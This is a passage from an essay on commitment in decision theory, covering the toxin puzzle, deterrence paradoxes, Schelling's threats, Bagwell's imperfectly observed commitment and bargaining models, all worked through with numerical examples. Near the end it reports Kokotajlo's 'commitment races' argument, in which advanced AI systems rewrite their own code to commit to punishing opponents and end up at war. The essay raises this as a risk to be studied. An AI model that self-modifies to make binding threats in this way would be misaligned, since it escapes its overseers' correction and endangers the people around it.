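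Gauthier considers the objection that the plan might be your stronger reason tonight and the pain your stronger reason tomorrow. He replies that someone who foresaw this change couldn't sincerely intend to drink. He also imagines you spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timed valve that will release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, a million dollars would be worth the discomfort. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink, since this gets you the same money without the miserable night.

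The comparison shows that being able to make up your mind would be valuable. But unlike someone strapped to the couch, someone who has only made up their mind still has to choose in the morning whether to drink. A CDT agent will choose not to, for the same reason that Meacham's agent with extra willpower does no better than one without it.

Michael Bratman disagrees with Gauthier and McClennen. He accepts that plans should have some stability, since people who kept reopening settled questions would get little done. But in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he replies that when the afternoon comes, you control only what you do from then on, and you can no longer affect whether you get the million. He contrasts this with resisting temptation. A pianist who has resolved not to drink wine before a performance may want some at dinner, but she will be glad afterwards if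 she refuses it. Someone who drinks the toxin will have no reason to be glad they drank it, because they would have had the money anyway.

Levy reaches the same conclusion by asking why last night's intention should count as a reason to drink. If it counts because it served your overall interests, you now serve them better by pouring the toxin away, since you keep the same money and avoid the pain. Levy also doesn't think the intention morally obliges you to drink, even if forming it amounted to making yourself a promise, because you made that promise purely for your own profit and nobody else depends on it.

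Kavka allows that someone who took pride in never breaking promises to themselves might find it easier to form the intention to drink the toxin. As with the pride that deters blackmailers, CDT would then recommend drinking if losing the pride were worse than a day of illness.

Bratman and Levy seem right about the choice in the afternoon, since drinking, like the traveller's payment, comes too late to contribute to the gain. Gauthier says it is mad not to be the sort of person who would drink. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would be good to be such a person, but won't become one through deliberation alone.

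### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

The toxin puzzle grew out of Kavka's earlier work on threats. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that believes only the threat of retaliation will prevent an attack by a nuclear-armed rival. The nation also believes it must really intend to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. But retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and perhaps endanger everyone else.

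Kavka argues that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Intentions usually matter because they lead to acts, but they can also have what he calls "autonomous effects", which don't depend on anyone carrying out the intention. A nation's intention to retaliate might prevent a war, in which case the occasion to retaliate would never arise.

He then argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. A vengeful agent could form it easily. So it might be right for a good agent to corrupt itself, perhaps through a re-education programme that would make it want revenge.

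One objection is that bluffing would be easier. Kavka answers that the agent can bluff while it tries to change, and keep bluffing if it fails. When so much is at stake, even a small chance of success may be worth the effort.

These paradoxes are about morality, but a purely self-interested agent faces the same difficulty whenever retaliating would harm it and gain it nothing. A CDT agent can't then intend to retaliate, so it needs a substitute for the intention. It could hand the decision to a commander who is eager for revenge or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka points out that the agent's own future self, suitably altered, could also carry out the retaliation.

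### When a threat is worth making

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if nobody retaliates and loses 50 if the defender does. If the probability of retaliation is r, attacking is worth

10(1 − r) − 50r = 10 − 60r

which is negative when r is above 1/6, or about 17%. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives a general formula for this threshold. If the attacker gains 1 when unpunished and loses X when punished, the threat must exceed 1/(1 + X). Here X is 5.

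A defender loses 40 if it is attacked and another 30 if it retaliates. Without a commitment, it will never retaliate, so the attacker attacks and the defender loses 40. Suppose the defender can install a machine that retaliates with probability r, and the attacker can inspect the machine. If deterrence were certain to work, the defender would lose only the price of the machine, even if it were set to retaliate against every attack, because no attack would come.

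Schelling gives several reasons why a threat might fail. The defender may have misjudged what the attacker wants, the message may not get through, or the attacker may already have committed himself. Let f be the probability of failure, and suppose for now that it is the same for every r above 1/6. The defender's expected loss with the machine is then

f(40 + 30r)

so a free machine is worth installing if this is less than 40. In terms of the inequality (q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k, the machine raises the chance of peace from zero to 1 − f, peace is worth 40 to the defender, and the expected cost k of keeping the commitment is 30rf.

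For any given f, the loss grows with r, so the best machine is the one whose r is only just high enough to deter. The defender loses 40 if it makes no threat, and has these expected losses if it does:

| Chance that deterrence fails | Retaliation certain | Retaliation just over one time in six |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 35 | 22.5 |
| 60% | 42 | 27 |
| 90% | 63 | 40.5 |

A machine that always retaliates is worth having only if f, the probability that deterrence fails, is below 4/7 (about 57%). A machine that retaliates just over one time in six is worth having if f is below 8/9 (about 89%). If f is 60%, the defender should therefore reject the machine that always retaliates but accept the one that retaliates much less often.

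Schelling observes that people incur a loss from their promises when they work and from their threats when they fail. The traveller in the desert is rescued because of his promise, so every extra point of reliability raises the amount he can expect to pay. The defender incurs a loss only if deterrence fails. If that happens 10% of the time, each extra percentage point of r adds only 0.03 to its expected loss. But if r falls slightly short of the threshold, the attacker always attacks, and the expected loss jumps from 4.5 to 45.

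A defender that doesn't know the threshold should therefore choose a higher probability of retaliation. Suppose the attacker's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and the threat also has a 10% chance of failing for unrelated reasons. A machine that retaliates one time in six deters only attackers who stand to gain less than 10, and the expected loss is about 24.8. Raising r to 2/7, about 29%, deters everyone whom the threat can influence and reduces the expected loss to about 4.9. Any further increase would only raise the expected loss from failed threats. Schelling acknowledges that his simpler result assumes the threat will certainly deter one kind of opponent, like burglars who steal for money, and won't deter the other, like burglars who steal for fun.

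Accidents are another reason to keep r low. A gun may go off before a robber's victim can comply, and a dog that is quicker to bite intruders may also be quicker to bite visitors. If a machine that always retaliates when provoked has a 5% chance of retaliating unprovoked, and this chance is proportional to r, then a machine that retaliates one time in six when provoked has a less than 1% chance of retaliating unprovoked.

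### Leaving something to chance

A CDT agent can't create a one-in-six threat by resolving to roll a die after an attack and retaliate on a six. If a six came up, it would do nothing, because it would lose 70 by retaliating and only 40 by doing nothing. A suitable device has to choose at random whether to retaliate and also carry out the retaliation.

Alternatively, an agent can do something now that makes disaster more likely, without having to decide later whether to cause it. Schelling calls this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up until a fatal crash is a real possibility and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't have to persuade the hitchhiker that he will crash on purpose, because the speed is already dangerous.

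If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the threat wouldn't work. The driver would have no reason to reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells another of Schelling's examples, in which two climbers roped together argue beside a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one could move closer to the edge, where both might fall if someone slipped.

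CDT can recommend taking such a risk because the act can still affect the other person. But the driver has to accept some danger even if the hitchhiker gives in, since it takes time to throw away a gun and slow down. He also has to keep choosing to drive fast. If the hitchhiker clearly won't give in, a driver who follows CDT will slow down, and a hitchhiker who expects this may wait. The threat is strongest when the danger builds quickly or the driver can't easily reverse it.

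### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Suppose a sincere threat to retaliate fails to prevent an attack. Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it was rational to adopt the policy of deterrence, it is also rational to carry out the threat, even though retaliating will now do no good. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think his calculations make sense only if a precommitment guarantees the retaliation.

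In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) agrees with Gauthier that forming the intention to retaliate can be rational, but denies that this makes retaliating rational. Gauthier had argued that someone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so it is consistent to approve of one and condemn the other. He adds that forming the intention may be right even though, unfortunately, it may cause the wrong act of retaliating.

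Lewis considers a possible difficulty for his view. To give yourself the intention to retaliate, you would have to give yourself something that would move you to do it, presumably a desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then satisfy one of your desires, so it might seem rational. Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would conflict with the rest of what you want.

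Lewis shows that it is consistent to approve of the intention to retaliate and condemn the retaliation. But the toxin puzzle suggests that an agent that accepts both judgements may be unable to form the intention just by deciding to. It would need to change its desires or remove its later choice. Lewis mentions ways to deter that don't require this intention, including making retaliation automatic and leaving it uncertain what might happen. He also doubts that US nuclear deterrence had the structure of Kavka's paradox.

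By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about most failed threats, and held that honouring a commitment is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than making no commitment would have. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than nothing. Retaliating does not, because in the deterrence example the defender loses 70 if it carries out the threat and would have lost only 40 if it had never made one.

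The new test also rules out some useful promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, two farmers consider helping each other. If they do, one has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. That averages 6.4, compared with 5 if he works alone, so he would benefit from promising to return the other's help. But if he was unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him worse off than never having made it, so by Gauthier's test he should break it. Foreseeing this, he can't sincerely make an unconditional promise. The other farmer would refuse a promise that applied only if he was lucky, because it would be worth 8 to her on average and she would get 9 by working alone.

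Gauthier responds by evaluating policies as well as individual commitments. His 1994 theory allows threats that belong to a beneficial policy, although MacIntosh (2013) describes it as counting only assurances as rational, and not threats. Suppose the defender faces ten attackers in turn and would lose 400 in total without threats. If it threatens every attacker with certain retaliation and only one attacks, retaliating brings its total loss to 70. Because this is much less than 400, Gauthier would count the retaliation as rational even if it did nothing to deter anyone else. CDT, by contrast, recommends retaliation only if the effect on later attackers is worth more than 30, because past successes are not an effect of retaliating now.

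Even a policy can't justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. Suppose retaliation would add 500 to the defender's loss instead of 30, but each threat had only a 1% chance of failing. The expected loss from each threat would then be 5.4, far below the loss of 40 from an undeterred attack. But if one of the ten threats failed, retaliating would leave the defender with a loss of 540, compared with 400 if it had never threatened anyone. Gauthier's agent would refuse to retaliate, and since it can foresee this, it can't sincerely make the threat. A CDT agent with a machine that it can't switch off could make the threat and, if it cared only about its expected loss, would give up as much as 34.6 per attacker to do so.

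## A first mover whose commitment is seen imperfectly

A machine that retaliates automatically deters an attacker only if he can tell that it is there. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight error in observing a commitment eliminates the whole benefit of making it. If Bagwell is right, the defender gains nothing from the machine even if an attacker who inspects it mistakes a real machine for a dummy, or a dummy for a real one, only once in a hundred times.

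### The advantage of moving first

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg showed in 1934 how a firm can gain by choosing its output before a rival does. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16, which is called the Cournot outcome. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader produces 6 units. The follower's best reply is to produce 3, so the price is 3 and the leader earns 18.

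The extra 2 is the leader's first-mover advantage, and it depends on commitment. If the follower were going to make 3 units regardless, the leader would prefer to make 4.5 and earn 20.25. It makes 6 only because the follower will see the leader's output and cut its own.

Moving first doesn't always help. When two evenly matched players spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize, standard theory predicts the same spending whether they move together or in turn. The theory predicts that earlier movers gain in some larger contests, but *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) reports an experiment in which they mostly didn't, because later movers responded aggressively.

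### Bagwell's example

Bagwell's example gives each player two options, S (for Stackelberg) and C (for Cournot). Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, lists the payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching the leader's choice. If they choose at the same time, both play C and each get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, the leader can expect 5 from S and 4 from C, so he commits to S.

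In the inequality (q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k, the leader gains V = 2 if the follower plays S and loses k = 1 by keeping the commitment. If making the commitment doesn't itself reduce the leader's payoff (c = 0), it is worth making only if it raises the chance that the follower plays S by more than one half. With perfect observation, it raises that chance from 0 to 1.

Now suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A pure-strategy equilibrium is one in which neither player randomises.

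The leader can't play S in a pure-strategy equilibrium. If he did, the follower would be certain that he had played S, so she would treat a C signal as an error and play S anyway. But if she plays S whatever she sees, he can switch to C and get 6. If instead she is certain that he plays C, she treats an S signal as an error and always plays C. He then gets 4 from C and would get only 3 from S, so he has no reason to switch. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and it gives him 4, the same as if he couldn't commit at all. The same argument works even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times.

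A follower who ignores the signal acts on a forecast she made before the leader moved, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. The leader's choice can't change that forecast, so q₁ equals q₀ and CDT gives him no reason to commit.

### The mixed equilibrium

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. There is also an equilibrium in which both players sometimes randomise and the outcome is close to what the leader could get with perfect observation.

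With a 1% error rate, the leader plays S with probability 0.99. He is then as likely to play S and produce a wrong signal (0.99 × 0.01) as to play C and produce a correct one (0.01 × 0.99). So after a C signal, the follower thinks each choice equally likely. Both of her options are then worth 2.5 to her, and she is willing to randomise. After an S signal, she is almost sure that he played S, so she plays S.

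Let x be the probability that she answers a C signal with S. The leader must also be willing to randomise, so S and C must be worth the same to him:

3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01x) = 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99x)

This gives x = 0.96/1.96, or about 49%, and an expected payoff of about 4.99 for the leader. The error lowers his payoff by only about 0.01.

More generally, if the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and expects 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε). That is about 4.88 when the error rate is 10% and 4.5 when it is 25%. Turocy's computations confirm that this equilibrium disappears above 25%, because the signal is then wrong too often for S to be worthwhile, even if the follower always trusts it.

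For error rates below 25%, there is a third equilibrium in which the leader rarely commits to S. At a 1% error rate, he plays S 1% of the time, the follower answers an S signal with S about 51% of the time, and his expected payoff is about 4.01.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Van Damme and Hurkens find no good reason to rule out mixed strategies, and propose a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the mixed equilibrium in which the leader nearly always commits. But that equilibrium is delicate because the leader is indifferent between S and C, and so has no reason to randomise in exactly the proportions that make the follower indifferent too. In the pure equilibrium, either player would lose by deviating. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) report in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that Oechssler and Schlag found almost all the evolutionary and learning processes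 they studied led to the Cournot outcome.

It is also unclear how far the reply extends beyond this example. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in typical games, adding a little noise to perfect observation leaves at least one equilibrium outcome roughly unchanged. But *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of games in which this fails. In these games, the payoffs from committing depend on prices that others choose from a continuous range.

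A better reply to Bagwell is that followers are rarely certain what the leader will do. Suppose the follower thinks there is at least a 2% chance of each choice, because the leader may be confused or have unusual aims. Even if she thinks S is 98% likely, a C signal is about twice as likely to be right (0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198) as wrong (0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098), so she plays C. By the same calculation, she trusts an S signal even if she thinks C is 98% likely, so she always follows the signal. A leader with the payoffs in the table gets 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so he commits, and neither player needs to randomise. With Bagwell's payoffs, this result holds whenever the signal's error rate is below 25% and the follower thinks each choice is more likely than a signal error.

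Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer similarly argue, in general terms, that when the follower is free to ignore the signal, commitment has value for the leader only if information about his choice has value for her, as it normally does when she is at all unsure of it. Bagwell's example shows that this is slightly too strong. In the equilibrium where the leader plays S 99% of the time, the follower gets 2.01 on average, and she would get the same if she ignored the signal and always played S. For commitment to have value, she has to be willing to respond to the signal, even if she gains nothing by it.

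### When the follower must pay to look

Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower who can see the leader's choice perfectly, but only if she pays to look. In a pure-strategy equilibrium she already knows what the leader does, so she won't pay even a tiny fee, and the leader gains nothing by committing.

A mixed equilibrium can again restore the advantage. With Bagwell's payoffs and a fee of 0.1 for looking, the leader plays S 90% of the time. The follower pays to look half the time and matches what she sees, and otherwise plays S without looking. The leader then gets 5, as much as he would if looking were free. If the fee is above 0.5, looking is not worth the fee to her, whatever she believes about his choice, and the advantage disappears.

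This solution is not available in every game. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) consider lobbyists who compete for a favourable law by choosing how much to spend. The leader always has a single best amount, so he won't randomise, and his rival never pays to find out what he spent. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to standard models of competing firms, but finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

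Morgan and Várdy contrast the lobbyists with athletes in a long-jump contest. Luck affects how far the first athlete jumps, so the second can't work out his distance just from knowing how hard he meant to try. This gives her a reason to look if looking is easy enough, and his effort can influence hers. This suggests that an agent may do better to show others the uncertain results of its commitment than a choice they think they can already predict.

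### Experiments

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin. They divided the students into three groups of 20 leaders and 20 followers, with signal error rates of 0%, 1% and 10%. Each group played five rounds, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In the two groups with errors, leaders hid their choices in envelopes and drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the signal written on the outside was correct. The players learned the true choices after each round.

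The payoffs, in German marks, were similar to Bagwell's. A leader who played S got 4.80 if the follower also played S and 1.60 if she didn't. A leader who played C got 6.40 or 3.20. The last two columns of this table come from the outcomes that Huck and Müller report over all five rounds:

| Error rate | Leaders choosing S, round 1 | Leaders choosing S, round 5 | Average payoff from S | Average payoff from C |
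|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4.47 | 3.34 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4.45 | 3.95 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4.55 | 3.79 |

Leaders would settle on C if they played Bagwell's pure equilibrium, but those whose choices were observed with error chose S more often as the rounds went on. In a further session with a 10% error rate, 22 people played ten rounds. Three of the 11 leaders chose S in the first round, and nine did so in each of the last three. Huck and Müller suspect that leaders whose choices were perfectly visible sometimes switched to C out of boredom.

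Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate. In the sessions with errors, they answered an S signal with C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%). When they could see the leader's choice with certainty, they answered S with C 10.4% of the time.

Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have reached the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. By the last round, the proportion of leaders choosing S was statistically consistent with it. But the test involved only 20 leaders in one session and 11 in the other, too few to rule out many alternatives, and few followers saw a C signal. S and C should also pay the leader equally in that equilibrium, but S paid an average of 0.76 marks more when the error rate was 10%. A simpler explanation is that followers trusted what they saw and leaders learned to exploit this. A CDT agent facing such followers should commit.

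In Morgan and Várdy (2004), *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, followers had to pay to see the leader's choice. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders kept their advantage when this cost was low and lost it when the cost was high. Both results are consistent with the mixed equilibrium, but only the loss at high cost is consistent with the pure one.

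### A clearer channel or a stronger one

Strengthening a commitment that is already certain to be kept is worth nothing to the agent. The value of a clearer signal depends on how the follower will respond. If she trusts the signal, the leader in Bagwell's example expects 5 − 2ε from committing, so reducing the error rate ε from 10% to 1% is worth 0.18 to him. If she is certain what he will do and ignores the signal, any improvement short of perfect observation is worth nothing.

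When the commitment might fail, an agent may have to choose between clarity and reliability. Suppose the leader's device makes him play S with probability h, and he plays C if it fails. The follower sees a report of whether he used the device, which is wrong with probability ε, but she can't see whether it held. If she trusts the report and knows h, she plays S after a report that he used the device only if h is above one half, a credibility threshold like the one for the stranded traveller's driver. Above it, the leader expects

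4 + 2(1 − ε) − h

from using the device. With h at 90% and ε at 10%, this is 4.9. Reducing the error rate to 1% would add 0.18, while raising reliability to 99% would cost him 0.09. But if h were only 40%, she would play C even after a clear report, so he should pay for reliability first.

It also matters whether a faulty channel gives a wrong message or none. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse games in which the follower either sees the leader's choice perfectly or sees nothing. With Bagwell's payoffs, if the probability that she sees it is above one half, the leader does better by playing S whatever an uninformed follower does. The follower can work this out, so in the only equilibrium she plays S even when she sees nothing, and the leader gets 5. A channel that loses one message in three can therefore be better for the leader than one that garbles one in a hundred, which gives him at most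 4.99 in equilibrium and might give him only 4. With the first channel, the leader would average about 4.33 by committing even if the follower played C whenever she saw nothing, compared with 4 if he didn't commit.

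## Two bargainers who can both commit

In Bagwell's game only the leader can commit, but in a negotiation both sides may want to. Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by binding himself, and that wealth, intelligence and strength often don't help. When both parties would prefer any terms within some range to no deal, each knows the other could back down from whatever terms he insists on within that range. A bargainer therefore has the advantage if his opponent can see that he is unable to back down.

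For example, union officials who want $2 may expect the company to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. If the officials then accepted $1.60, they might lose their posts, or the members might strike anyway. Similarly, a government can send negotiators abroad bound by a law that its legislature won't meet in time to change.

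But the company may also have committed itself. In Schelling's "cross my heart" society, whoever commits first gets his price for the house, whether that is the buyer's $16,000 or the seller's $19,000. When they negotiate by letter and may both end up committed, Schelling adds, the advantage may go to a bargainer who is known to be unable to receive messages. No message can stop him from committing, so only the other's restraint can prevent a stalemate. If both sides fear a stalemate, they may agree to negotiate in secret, so that neither can stake its reputation on a public demand.

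### An illustrative model

A deliberately simplified model shows when restraint makes sense. Two CDT agents, A and B, are going to divide a sum of 1. Before they meet, each can try to bind itself to demand 0.8, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. Neither can see what the other has done until they meet, and by then it is too late to commit. An agent that isn't bound will accept 0.2 rather than get nothing. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

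| | B unbound | B bound |
|---|---|---|
| A unbound | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| A bound | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Let b be the probability A assigns to B ending up bound. Being bound is worth 0.8(1 − b) to A, and being unbound is worth 0.5(1 − b) + 0.2b. The difference is 0.3 − 0.5b, so A should try to bind itself if b is below 0.6. The reliability q of A's own device doesn't affect this answer, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. In the inequality (q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k, the left side is q(1 − b) × 0.3, the price c is zero, and the expected cost k of keeping the commitment is qb × 0.2.

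If B has the same kind of device, b is q if B tries to commit and zero if it doesn't. When q is below 0.6, each agent should therefore try to commit regardless of what the other does. If both try at q = 0.5, a quarter of their bargains fail and each expects 0.375, compared with 0.5 if neither had a device. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Charging for the devices could solve it. At q = 0.5, trying is worth 0.15 to an agent whose opponent doesn't try and 0.025 to one whose opponent does. At a price of 0.03, an agent would therefore lose by trying if its opponent also tried, but would still gain by trying alone. A price above 0.15 would stop them both.

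When q is above 0.6, the game becomes Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each agent now wants to try only if the other doesn't. If the devices never fail and only A uses one, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2. If nothing distinguishes the two agents, there is also an equilibrium in which each tries with probability 0.6/q, which leaves the other indifferent:

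| Reliability of the devices | Chance that each agent tries | Chance of no deal | Each agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 6% | 0.469 |
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 0.375 |
| 80% | 75% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |

The agents may not find this equilibrium. Suppose the devices never fail and each agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other will use one. Each expects 0.72 from binding itself and 0.47 from not doing so. Both therefore bind themselves and get nothing.

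Larger demands make restraint less likely, because an agent loses little by colliding with an opponent who would have left it almost nothing. If a bound agent demands d instead of 0.8, A should try to commit when b is below 2d − 1. This threshold is 0.8 for a demand of 0.9 and 1 for a demand for everything.

### Breakdown without mistakes

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, was the first to analyse Schelling's idea in a formal game. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns the penalty he would suffer for backing down, and then decides whether to stick to his demand. Crawford showed that bargaining can break down in this game, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown if high penalties are unlikely.

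Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) keeps Crawford's assumption that backing down costs more than the whole sum with probability q, and otherwise costs nothing. Its only change is that if both bargainers back down, each gets what the other offered him plus half of whatever is left. With q at 0.4, one equilibrium has both bargainers demanding 0.7 of the sum and backing down whenever it is free. A bargainer who can back down for free expects 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if he sticks to his demand. If he backs down, he gets 0.3 when the other sticks and 0.5 when the other backs down too, which also averages 0.42. Asking for only 0.3 at the start would have got him 0.3, so both ask for 0.7. In 16% of cases, backing down would cost each of them more than the whole sum, so neither does.

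They could avoid this by each asking for half, but if q is below one half, one of them will want to ask for more. The calculation is easiest when the costs become public before anyone has to decide. Suppose the first bargainer asks for almost everything and the second asks for half. With probability q(1 − q), only the first is stuck, and he gains nearly 0.5 compared with an even split. With probability q², both are stuck, and he loses 0.5. Otherwise he can still accept the half that the second is offering. The gain is more likely than the loss whenever q is below one half.

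Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) removes both the private information and the later decision. Each negotiator can pay a small cost to attempt a commitment, which binds with a probability q that both know. Suppose we repeatedly discard strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. If attempts can fail, only one outcome survives, in which both negotiators try to commit to taking everything and fail to agree with probability q². If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. One side gets the whole sum in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict.

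In the illustrative model, a device that always works can lead to less waste than one that works nine times out of ten. If B tries to bind itself to demand everything, A gains 0.5q(1 − q) by trying too. At q = 0.9, this is 0.045, so both try if the device costs less than that. They then fail to agree 81% of the time, and each expects only 0.095 minus the price. At q = 1, A gains nothing by trying, so even a tiny price is enough to make it give in.

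Each bargainer in these models knows the odds and knows that the other will probably try to commit. Each tries anyway because the attempt might succeed when the other's fails. Given what the other is doing, each is right to take this gamble, even though it can end in breakdown.

Dutta shows that the conclusion depends on how costs vary. Suppose both bargainers face the same cost of backing down, which can take any value in a range, and each observes it with a tiny error. A demands 0.9 and B demands 0.7. A would get 0.3 minus the cost by accepting B's terms, and B would get 0.1 minus the cost by accepting A's. If the cost is between 0.1 and 0.3, only A has a reason to give way. Dutta proves that with small enough errors, A also gives way at lower costs, where either of them might otherwise have done so. Each therefore wants to make the smaller of two incompatible demands, and in equilibrium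 their demands are compatible, provided they don't randomise. Breakdown also disappears when the two costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

This large difference depends on whether a greedy demand makes the opponent less likely to concede. Dutta's example is the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side knew at first how much support it would lose by backing down. Hazare then attracted an enormous following, so he stood to lose much more by retreating than the government did, and the government gave way. Dutta's assumption that the loss from backing down varies gradually with the size of the concession suits politicians, whose voters may forgive a small one. Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption suits a machine that either locks or doesn't, whatever the other side has demanded.

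Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* later studied bargaining that can continue indefinitely, with commitments that remain costly to abandon. The parties agree immediately if they won't follow a plan that both would want to renegotiate. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* extends the problem to groups in which each member can declare a minimum share and vote against anything less. If every member must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and an efficient one exists only if the group is small and the declarations are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can leave out a member who asks for too much.

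### Racing to commit first

In these models, the bargainers make their demands at the same time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that can choose how early to commit. He focuses on what he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how the present situation came about. A CDT agent fits this description if it cares only about what it will get. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

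Two such agents can end up racing to commit first. Suppose the devices in the illustrative model never fail, and commitments are now visible as soon as anyone makes them. If A commits first, B will see this and settle for 0.2, leaving A with 0.8. If A waits, B may commit first, and A will have to settle for 0.2.

Kokotajlo says that which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, and not necessarily on which acts earlier by the clock. If B works out on Monday that A is certain to bind itself on Friday, B has reason to hold back, even though A hasn't done anything yet. An agent may therefore want to commit before it has thought much about its opponents, in case it discovers something that would make it give in.

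Not knowing about the other agent helps a CDT agent only if it changes what the other agent does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that B is already bound. Without looking, A's best choice is to bind itself, which is worth 0.4. If A could look first, it would bind itself only if B was unbound, and would expect 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. But if B has yet to decide and can see that A will bind itself without looking, B will hold back and A will get 0.8. Schelling's unreachable bargainer benefits from ignorance in the same way.

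An agent that commits early may choose its commitment badly. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each think briefly about these problems and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two systems meet years later, they end up at war.

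The two standards can conflict. Suppose two machines have to divide 100 units of energy, and the first can use all of it but the second can use at most 50 units. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 50. That gives the second machine everything it can use, but the first only half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first machine about 67 units and the second about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If the first machine has bound itself to this standard and the second to Nash's, they will demand a total of about 117 units, and each will regard the other as demanding more than its fair share.

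Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make bad commitments, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, although they would collectively benefit from learning more first. They may therefore commit while they are less wise than they will later become. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to make any commitment she liked.

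Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this problem might be worse for advanced AI than for people. A program could commit itself to carrying out a terrible punishment by altering its code, whereas few people can summon lifelong resolve at will. Its threats might also be more credible and harder to retaliate against. And it might care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents that would take advantage of weakness. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and says he isn't certain the problem is a big one, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing it.

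He considers the pressure especially strong among agents that never interact and only reason about one another. This part of the argument has less force for CDT agents. As in Retro Blackmail, a CDT agent won't accept a loss to influence a forecast that someone has already made from an old copy of its code. But it has reason to commit quickly if others are about to study it, because anyone who examines it before it commits will base their forecast on the uncommitted version.

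### Refusing to give in

One answer is to refuse to reward anyone for committing first. An agent that will never accept less than half gives others no reason to bind themselves to demand 0.8, much as Parfit's islander hoped to end his slavery by ignoring threats. If A visibly binds itself to this policy while B is still undecided, B will stay unbound, because it can then get 0.5, whereas it would get nothing if it bound itself to demand 0.8.

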